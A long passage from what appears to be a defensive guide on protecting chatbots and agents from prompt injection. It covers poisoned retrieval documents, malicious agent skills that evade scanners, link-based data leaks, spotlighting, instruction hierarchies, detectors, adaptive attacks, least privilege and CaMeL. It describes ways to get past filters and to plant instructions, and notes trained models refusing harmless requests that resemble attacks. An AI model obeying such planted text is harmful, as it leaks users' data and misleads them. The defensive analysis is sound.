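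Redesigning the chatbot can therefore reduce the damage considerably, but even the best design gave the false answer about a quarter of the time. Vetting prevents the damage from any document it keeps out. The last column shows a second reason to vet, unrelated to attackers. In the simplest design, an ordinary mistake in the knowledge base spoiled about half the answers it reached.

More recent attacks also work with one document. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (October 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report success on 82 per cent of questions in two of three test sets against a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. On the third set, the new attack succeeded on 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for an older one. PoisonedRAG, limited to a single document, succeeded on 14 to 34 per cent. Poisoned documents also work against larger and newer models. In *Semantic Chameleon*, a March 2026 study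 of five models, the success rate ranged from 46.7 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 93.3 per cent for Llama 4, but with only 15 scenarios, those rates represent seven and 14 successes.

Many of these documents contain no instructions, only a false statement in ordinary prose. A filter that looks for instructions will miss them, but checking who wrote a document works equally well whether or not it contains instructions.

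Laboratory results can also exaggerate the danger. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) objects that most tests of prompt injection guarantee that the planted text reaches the model, for instance by having the user ask for the email that contains it. In Korn's experiment, the attack text contained the target question and the search nearly always found that text, while the standard search found the ordinary false passage only about 61.5 per cent of the time. An attacker who cannot guess what people will ask has a harder job, but customers' questions to a company's chatbot are often easy to guess.

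The same fact helps the defender. A company can take the 100 most common questions from its logs, run them through the search, and have someone read the ten passages each one returns. That is at most 1,000 passages, however large the knowledge base, and they affect the most users. New documents can wait in a queue until the person responsible for the subject approves them. Support tickets should not go into the knowledge base directly. If a ticket contains something useful, a staff member can write a new entry in their own words.

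### Skills and other add-ons

Add-ons need the most careful vetting because the agent is supposed to follow what they contain. A skill, for example, is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or other files, that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. Once someone installs it, its author can give the agent instructions without disguising them as data.

In early February 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company Koi had found 341 malicious skills, about 12 per cent, among the 2,857 it examined on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw agent skills. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was a program that steals passwords and other data from Apple computers. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). By 5 February, a second team had attributed at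 least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains why the campaign took so little effort. Anyone with a file of instructions and an account more than a week old could publish a skill. The marketplace did not verify identities, so nobody could have told the twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers. The attackers also chose names that resembled popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. A deployer who picks the skill with the most downloads may therefore be relying on a count that an attacker has inflated.

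Not every marketplace has such a high share of malicious skills. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or about one in 630. The survey counted only confirmed cases, so its rate is not directly comparable with the higher one. Most known cases also involve a fake prerequisite, which *MalSkillBench* (2026) found in 607 of the 703 malicious skills it examined from ClawHub. A reviewer who refused any skill that asks for an unfamiliar program would have avoided most of these, but the pattern reflects a few large campaigns and may not last.

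ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill when it is published and daily after that. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* warned that scanning could not catch targeted attacks written in natural language. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, then found five malicious skills still available between February and May. One hid its harmful command in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files.

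Another of the five, money-radar, was presented as a way to compare banks and brokers. The skill required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any financial question, and to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time, so whoever installed the skill had let a stranger choose which products their agent recommended. The skill doesn't look like malware, and the user would see only what seemed to be expert advice.

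Skills can also change after they pass a check. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless test skill that sent agents to an outside web page, which AIR could rewrite after the scan. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Criminals used a similar method on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. They copied existing skills, waited until the copies had collected downloads, then added code to steal passwords and keys. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though many of those may belong to the same users. After the skills were removed from the registry, they remained on machines that had already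 installed them.

The safest way to use a public skill is to have a reviewer read every file in it, copy the approved version into a store that the company controls, and turn off automatic updates. If the skill fetches instructions from an outside address, the reviewer either copies those instructions into the package or rejects the skill, because the text at that address could change after the review. Unit 42 also recommends comparing the skill's network traffic with its documentation. An undocumented connection is a good reason to review the skill again. The same steps work for tools and their descriptions.

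### Links

An agent that starts on an approved page may follow a link to another page. The new page can contain planted text, and the link's address can carry private data to an attacker's server, as in EchoLeak.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link that begins on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of public addresses, collected by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if it is in the index; otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning first. An address that somebody has just extended with a user's name is very unlikely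 to be in the index. OpenAI uses the same protection in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its research agent.

OpenAI says the check only stops data from leaking through the address. A page in the index can still contain a planted instruction. The check may also miss a leak spread over several requests. For example, the July 2026 attack made Claude spell out a user's name by following links, and all the pages involved could have been in a public index.

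A deployer with an allowlist can also apply it to links. The software should check every address in a redirect chain against the list, including the destination, and stop if any is not listed. This prevents attackers from using a trusted site's redirect to reach an unlisted page. It also keeps text planted on unlisted pages out of the context, which OpenAI's index is not designed to do.

### Recounting the office assistant

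With all its features, the office assistant had 16 paths from a source to an action. Suppose the company now limits the assistant's web access to a fixed list of sites and its shared files to those that colleagues wrote themselves. The assistant can still reply, send mail, write files and make payments.

| Source | Rule after vetting | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Only sites on a fixed list | 0 |
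| Shared files | Only files written by colleagues | 0 |
| Incoming mail | No restriction | 4 |
| Calendar invitations | No restriction | 4 |

With two sources and four actions, eight paths remain. This count is correct only if the admitted sources are clean. If an attacker places text on one of the listed sites, the four paths from web pages return, bringing the total to 12.

Halving the number of paths doesn't necessarily halve the expected loss either. In the earlier example, the path from mail to payments cost 500 times as much as the one from web pages to replies, and the company has closed only the less costly one. This is common because the sources easiest to restrict are often not the ones an attacker would choose.

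### How well the case holds up

A site's reputation is weak evidence of who wrote the text on it. Guo and Wei (2026) note in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* that chatbots increasingly base their answers on what users post on the web. In the Common Crawl study described earlier, about a fifth of the planted instructions were in text not supplied by the site's operator. A deployer can deal with much of this by keeping allowlist entries narrow and removing comments. These measures fail for forums and marketplaces, where the chatbot needs the text that strangers post, so a deployer should count such sites as outsider-writable however well known they are.

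Attackers also take over trusted accounts. The compromised version of Cline, for example, came through a tool that developers already used. Vetting cannot prevent this, but it makes the attacker's job harder, since breaking into a colleague's account takes more effort than publishing a web page. For documents that many answers depend on, a company can require a second person to approve each edit, so that one stolen password is not enough to change them. The company should still set the assistant's permissions on the assumption that an approved source will someday be compromised.

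A company can protect itself more completely against changes made after approval, at least for stable material, by approving the text as well as the address. Its software stores a fingerprint of each approved page, a short code calculated from the content, and holds back any version with a different fingerprint until someone has looked at it. This adds almost no work for a travel policy that changes twice a year. A news site changes every few minutes, so the company can only approve the publisher and rely on its editors.

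Email is the hardest source to vet. An assistant that reads only messages from colleagues is much safer, but it cannot handle an order from a new customer, and the company may have bought it to read such messages. A partial solution is to let messages from unknown senders into the context only when the user asks about them. This rule would have kept the EchoLeak email out of Copilot's context, but it doesn't protect a user who asks for a summary of today's inbox. Allowing known senders also requires the mail system to confirm that a message came from the address it shows, and it doesn't stop attacks sent from suppliers' accounts that attackers have broken into.

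The drawback of a narrow list is easiest to see in a research assistant, whose users want sources they did not already know about. A company can measure the loss by running last month's questions with and without the list and having someone who doesn't know which is which compare the answers. If the difference is small, the company can keep the list and let staff request additions. If it is large, the company may do better with two assistants, one that searches the open web without access to private data, and one that works with company files and never opens an unlisted page. The separation fails if the first assistant's reports go automatically to the second, because the reports may contain text from the open web.

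### Which chatbots benefit most

Vetting carries most of the protection when the operator, or people the operator knows, can write everything the chatbot needs.

| Chatbot | What can still get in after vetting | How much of the protection vetting provides |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant that answers from company policies | Text from a compromised staff account | Most |
| Shop chatbot that reads product pages without reviews | Product text from suppliers, if the shop copies it | Most |
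| Coding agent with approved packages and skills | Bug reports and code from outside contributors | A good part, less for public projects |
| Shopping or booking agent | Descriptions that sellers write | Little |
| Mail assistant | Messages from strangers | Little |
| Open-web research assistant | Most of the web | Little |

A company can restrict the shopping agent to one reputable marketplace that verifies every seller, which removes fraudulent sellers. But an honest seller with a good product also has a reason to plant an instruction, as in the product-promotion experiment.

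## Screening text that comes from admitted sources

Even after the company vets its sources, the office assistant still has to read mail and calendar invitations from strangers. The company cannot keep that text out of the context, but it can make the model less likely to obey instructions in it. Software can mark the text as coming from outside, the model's developer can train the model to give some sources priority over others, and a separate program can inspect the text before the model reads it. In the formula for expected loss, these measures reduce p, the share of attempts that succeed, but not L, the average loss from a success.

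### Marking outside text

Spotlighting makes outside text look different to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, describes three forms. In each, ordinary software adds markers to the outside text or rewrites it before the model receives it. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in that text.

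- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a marker throughout the text, for example by replacing every space, so that "near the station" becomes "near^the^station".
- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which turns it into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read base64 directly.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, at least half of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, 8 per cent of attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. Encoding also made GPT-3.5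 Turbo much worse at its ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest.

They advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the marker can imitate it and make planted text appear to lie outside the marked passage. Using a new random marker for each request makes this much harder. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30⁵, or about 24 million, possible markers. Datamarking that only replaces spaces leaves an instruction written without spaces unmarked, so the software should insert markers at random positions instead.

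Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test on Google's Gemini with a marker after every eight characters of an email. It suggests that the markers help mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, so that the model is less likely to recognise it as something to obey. If so, spotlighting teaches the model less about where text came from than its design implies, and its effect will vary with the wording and language of the attack.

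Microsoft (2025) lists spotlighting among the defences it uses and has offered customers a preview version in Prompt Shields, its detection service.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Spotlighting leaves the model unchanged, but a developer can also train the model to give some sources priority over others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed ranking the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then anything a tool returns.

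The OpenAI researchers trained the model on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting and trained another model to plant such instructions in search results.

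GPT-3.5 Turbo became much more resistant after this training, even to attacks unlike those it had trained on, such as instructions in the results of other tools. It also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues thought powerful attacks would probably still work.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI study, state the hierarchy as a mathematical rule. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes down the ranks from system to developer, user and tool. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank i, then

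Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model should therefore follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. This rule doesn't protect the apartment-hunter if the planted listing meets every criterion the user stated. An instruction to recommend that listing then conflicts with no higher-ranked instruction, so the outsider can choose among the acceptable answers. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction in a web page, which prevents this but could also stop an agent from following an installation guide that its user had asked it to follow.

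Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short program can grade. Another model wrote conflicting messages, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them. Then 127 paid testers attacked the original and retrained models, adjusting their attempts as they went. Their success rate per task fell from 36.2 to 11.7 per cent, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model and 33 against the original. Adding a second copy of the model to check the answers lowered the rate to 7.1 per cent. These tasks involved no web pages or mail, so the figures cannot be carried over to an office assistant.

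The share of prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's own fixed set, but only from 88 to 91 per cent on CyberSecEval 2, an outside test. The perfect score therefore did not mean that the model was immune.

Training can also fail on long inputs. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign 8B, a small model trained to resist planted instructions. None of the attacks succeeded on short inputs, but 78 per cent did after the researchers added harmless text around them.

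The application also has to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained on the hierarchy gives more weight to any text with a privileged label. Such training would make a planted review more powerful in the website plug-ins that passed customer reviews to the model as system messages.

### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector is a program that scores each fetched text. It is usually a small language model trained on harmless texts and known attacks. If the score is above a threshold, the software can remove the passage, stop the task or warn the main model. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

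Detectors differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026) ran them on harmless tool results from the AgentDojo benchmark. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9 per cent of the results, which would have stopped 3.1 per cent of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1 per cent, which would have stopped 69.1 per cent. A typical false alarm was a password confirmation. ProtectAI v2 had flagged only 0.5 per cent of ordinary web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, so a deployer has to measure false alarms on the kinds of text the assistant will receive.

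Suppose the office assistant handles 200 harmless tasks a day, similar to those in the benchmark, and a member of staff needs five minutes to check each one the detector stops. At these rates, Wolf Defender would stop about six tasks a day, which would take half an hour to check. ProtectAI v2 would stop 138, which would take eleven and a half hours.

Longer tasks make this worse. If a detector flags a share f of harmless texts, and a task involves n of them, it stops about

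1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

of the tasks, assuming that the false alarms are independent. At 0.9 per cent, an agent that reads 50 texts for a research question would be interrupted 36 per cent of the time.

Few of the alarms would be real. Khodayari and Acharya found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. If a detector caught 90 per cent of those and flagged 0.9 per cent of harmless pages, about one alarm in 1,240 would be genuine. The share of genuine alarms would be higher for mail, which attackers can aim at a particular company. Still, someone who has dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss a real one. The software can instead remove the flagged passage and let the task continue, which takes less time, but the assistant may then miss something the user needed. An outsider could also hide a document from the assistant by adding a sentence that sets off the detector.

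Raising the threshold does not always prevent false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors were often highly confident when they wrongly flagged harmless text, so changing the threshold could not correct those errors. Text about attacks is especially difficult. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3 per cent of 2,386 harmless security documents, many of which quoted or discussed attacks. A company's security team might find such a detector unusable.

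Software can divide a long document into segments and inspect each one, but choosing the segment size involves another compromise. *LongPIBench* found that larger segments led most detectors to miss more attacks, while smaller ones produced more false alarms, and no detector did well on both measures.

The format of a page also affects detection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that the share of attacks some detectors caught fell by 14 to 16 percentage points when web pages were converted to Markdown, a simple text format, even though the conversion kept all of the planted text. A specialised detector with only 0.8 billion parameters balanced missed attacks and false alarms better than any of the general models tested. Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the fewest false alarms of the leading general models, still flagged 3.8 to 4.8 per cent of harmless pages. The study also found that a model may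 follow a planted instruction while working on a task, even if it recognises the instruction when asked to look for one. Ordinary software, rather than the model doing the task, should therefore decide how to act on the detector's result.

### Anthropic's browser test

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, that shows how much a detector can add to a trained model. Anthropic had trained Claude on simulated web pages containing planted instructions, rewarding it for recognising them and refusing to comply. Classifiers also scanned all untrusted content, including images and hidden text, and changed Claude's behaviour when they found an attack. The new safeguards improved both the classifiers and the response to a detected attack.

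An automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

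The old safeguards gave Opus 4.5 almost no added protection, while the new ones stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. Even the most vulnerable model with the new safeguards resisted attacks better than Opus 4.5 without them. A deployer therefore learns very little about a product's protection from the fact that it "has a classifier".

These rates count individual attacks, so the share of environments breached at least once in 100 attempts could be much higher than 1.4 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The true figure was probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the weakest environments. Anthropic wrote that even a 1 per cent rate "represents meaningful risk". It did not publish a false-alarm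 rate with these results, so they don't show how often the safeguards interfered with legitimate use.

### Layers for a document-store chatbot

A deployer who cannot retrain the model can still add several layers of screening around it. In June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a test of this approach on customer-support chatbots that answer from a store of 500 documents. The first layer screens the user's question. The second labels each text by its source, gives the model rules for which sources to obey, and scans retrieved passages for known attack patterns. The third checks the answer for signs of a takeover, such as text copied from the system prompt. Together, the layers added a median delay of 61 milliseconds.

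| Layers in use | Attack success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Question screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels and passage scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Labels, scan and answer check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The fall from 71.4 to 11.3 per cent is an average over GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now old models. The result supports using more than one layer, since an attack that gets past the passage scan may still show up in the answer.

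The false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent looks too low. The other layers blocked 7.4 per cent of harmless questions when used without question screening, and adding another filter should not unblock any of them. Ahmed and colleagues explain the drop by saying that fewer attacks reached the answer check, but that does not explain why fewer harmless questions were blocked. The full system's real rate is probably at least 7 per cent. The test also used only 224 harmless questions and did not measure how often the passage scan rejects harmless documents, a rate that matters more to a company with a large knowledge base.

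Although the attacker in this study did not know about the defence or adapt to it, 32 attacks got through. Twelve used phrasing that the question screening missed, and eight relied on hints in retrieved documents rather than explicit instructions.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how well such filters stop an attacker who keeps trying. In this experiment, which Willison summarised, adaptive attacks got past most of 12 published defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although attack success rates in the original tests were mostly near zero. Ten of the defences target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks. They include spotlighting, models trained on known attacks, and four detectors.

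Nasr and colleagues ran one fixed attack and an automated attacker against the defences they could test on AgentDojo. The automated attacker could revise its text up to 800 times, and they counted its attack as a success if any version worked.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
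| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |

GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, even without a defence, so a detector that did nothing would have scored perfectly when tested on that model with the same attack. Yet the adaptive attacker succeeded against the undefended model in 75 per cent of cases. An attack success rate near zero on a fixed set of texts shows only that a system resists those texts, and it may have learned to do so from the same public collections that the testers used.

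The table also shows why false alarms alone are not enough to judge a detector. Prompt Guard hardly interfered with the agent's work but did little to stop the fixed attack. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection, but it made the agent fail nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete.

Some features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The attacker was allowed 800 tries, which makes any defence look worse than a single try would, although it typically took only 14 to beat spotlighting on Gemini. The attacker could also see the agent's responses and the detector's scores. A stranger emailing a company gets no such feedback, but could practise against the same detector if it is for sale. Spotlighting may also deserve a better test, because Nasr and colleagues describe the version that uses delimiters, which its inventors had advised against.

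Human attackers did even better than the automated one. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Together, they succeeded on all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both they and the automated attacker had attempted. The automated attacker succeeded on 69 per cent of them.

Nasr and colleagues think detectors are still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and most of the attacks researchers have found on the web so far are unsophisticated. They also argue that training against attacks is meaningful only if the attacks keep improving during training. Guo and colleagues later trained GPT-5-Mini in roughly this way, and human attackers still succeeded in more than a tenth of their tasks.

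### Whether a filter can be a security boundary

In computer security, a boundary is a line that an attacker cannot cross without breaking the mechanism that enforces it. Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make the attack less likely to succeed. Spotlighting, trained hierarchies and detectors are all probabilistic, and security specialists disagree about how much a deployer can rely on them.

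David C argues that screening cannot serve as a boundary, for the same reason he rejects the comparison with SQL injection. He is particularly wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He accepts that marking outside text makes attacks harder. OpenAI reports that programs that screen an agent's inputs usually miss fully developed attacks.

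Hines and colleagues, who invented spotlighting, compare it to an early fix for telephone networks, which sent control signals and voices over the same line. Engineers moved the control tones to frequencies outside the range of speech. This prevented accidental interference, but people who learned to imitate the tones could make free long-distance calls. The lasting solution was a separate channel for control signals, and Hines and colleagues say that current language models offer no practical equivalent.

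Companies that rely more on filters do not claim that filtering guarantees protection. Microsoft argues that nobody yet knows how to detect planted instructions deterministically, so a system that has to read strangers' text is better off with an imperfect filter than with none. OpenAI, as quoted by The Decoder, calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" but is optimistic that finding attacks and responding quickly can greatly reduce the real-world risk. Anthropic acted on a similar view when it decided, partly because of improved results, to offer Claude for Chrome to everyone on its Max plan, although some attacks still succeeded.

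There is a strong case against treating a filter as a security boundary, because its measured success rate is an average over the attacks that somebody happened to try, and a determined attacker will look for the exceptions. Passwords and random markers also involve chance, but if an attacker has one chance in 24 million of guessing a marker, knowing more about the design doesn't improve those odds. A deployer can use a filter to lower the expected loss, but the decision to let the assistant make payments should depend on checks that ordinary software applies to the payment itself, not on how well the filter scored.

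No comparable check exists for a slanted answer, so once the assistant has to read the listings, the apartment-hunter relies mostly on screening for protection. Screening is weakest against a listing that slants the answer through persuasive wording without including an instruction.

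## Limiting what the chatbot may do

Some planted instructions will get past vetting and screening. A deployer should therefore assume that the chatbot will eventually obey one, and should limit in advance the harm it could do. In the formula for expected loss, limits on the chatbot's authority reduce L, the average loss from a successful attack, and can remove some attack paths from the sum.

Least privilege is an old principle in computer security that a program should have only the authority its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at several levels. A deployer can limit which tools the agent sees, when it may call them, which recipients or amounts it may specify, how much data the tools return, and how much authority the agent passes to a helper agent.

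### Five steps

The company can reduce the office assistant's authority in the following order, so that it doesn't waste effort restricting tools it is about to remove.

1. Remove every tool that the task does not need. If staff seldom ask the assistant to pay anything, they can go back to making payments themselves.
2. Split reading from acting. The part of the system that reads strangers' text should have no tools that send or change anything, and the part with those tools should never read strangers' text.
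3. Narrow each remaining permission. The assistant can draft mail without sending it, open one folder instead of the whole drive, and see when the user is busy without reading the descriptions of events.
4. Restrict where data can go. The software should send mail only to listed recipients, fetch only listed addresses, and refuse to load outside images in the chat window, since EchoLeak sent data out through an image.
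5. Make the receiving system check every request. The mail server, file store or payment service should establish for itself which user a request is for and whether that user may make it.

Removing tools that a task doesn't need can by itself prevent many attacks. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, where 152 planted instructions succeeded against an unprotected agent. When the model first selected the tools needed for the user's request and lost access to the rest, 20 succeeded. An attack can still work if it needs only the selected tools.

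*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every visible tool as authority the agent already holds, and argues that high-risk tools should appear only when a step requires them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) takes a less restrictive approach to agents that choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. It leaves the tools available and tries both a system prompt and further training to make the agents prefer the weaker one. This may prevent accidents, but the model still chooses the tool, so a planted instruction can influence the choice.

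Some tools can do more than their names suggest. On many computers, the standard command for finding files can also run code on each file it finds. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend replacing it with a tool that can only search. They add that even narrow tools need limits on where they can send data, because an agent that can only find and move files could still move confidential ones to a public network drive.

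Their example of a furniture shop's chatbot illustrates the last step. If the chatbot's own account can return any order, a customer may be able to trick it into returning someone else's. If the order system requires the customer's login, that request fails even if the chatbot sends it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise giving an agent at most its user's access rights, and fewer where possible. Restricting rights further is particularly important against indirect prompt injection, because the attacker acts through the victim's own account. A payment service that checks only whether the user may make payments would approve a fraudulent one, so it also needs a spending limit or a fixed list of payees.

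### Six designs that keep outside text away from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models. They propose six designs for agents with narrower jobs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Design | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
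|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A shop chatbot links to the customer's last order or to the password settings | Trick a user into pasting text that triggers a listed action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any outside text | To send the day's schedule to the user's boss, it plans one calendar read and one email | Change the body of the email through a calendar entry, but not the recipient |
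| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines | One copy per file answers whether it is an invoice, and the agent mails the invoices to accounting | Pass off a malicious file as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text but has no tools | The reading model finds an email address, and the planning model uses it without seeing it | Supply a wrong address |
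| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | A program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries, and mails the result | Change the text that the program sends |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | A car dealer's chatbot looks up current offers, then answers without the customer's plea for a discount | Plant instructions in the data that the query returns |

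Map-reduce would suit a shop that wants its chatbot to use customer reviews. A separate copy of the model reads each review and fills in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and ordinary software adds up the results. An attacker who plants a review can still get the reviewed product marked well in every category, as with an ordinary false review, but cannot affect how the model reads the other reviews.

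Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a mail and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness by planning its actions in advance, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. The contents of those actions are harder to protect. If the user replies to an attacker's email, an instruction planted in it could make the assistant add private information to the reply, encoded in invisible characters. Letting the assistant email only the user's co-workers would stop data from leaving the company, but a planted instruction could still make it ask one of them to approve something dangerous.

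### CaMeL, from request to action

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), the best-known code-then-execute system, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain how it works in *CaMeLoT* (2026), with a short example program. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him that the meeting is at three.

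1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the channel's messages and stores them in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, with no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. If one of the messages contains a planted instruction, this model may obey it, but all it can do is return the wrong text.
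4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address inherits the labels of the messages it came from.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter gives the proposed tool call and its labels to a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call. A policy might refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

The policy is necessary because a fixed plan protects only the sequence of actions. Without the policy, an attacker could post a false address for Bob, and the program would send the message there. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but the capabilities Hardy recommended were references that granted access to a file.

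Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that designs of this type reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

*Can CaMeLs Talk* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) gives more recent figures for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the plan from outside text.

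| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion, using 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in the test. The planner cannot see the data, so it has to anticipate what the data will look like, and better models seem to do this more accurately.

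All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the hand-off between agents. In a separate demonstration, in which every agent was running CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never read the summary, but its program inserted it into the request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

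Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. After this change, no attack succeeded, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average. A company that splits its assistant into a reader and an actor needs a similar rule for the reader's reports.

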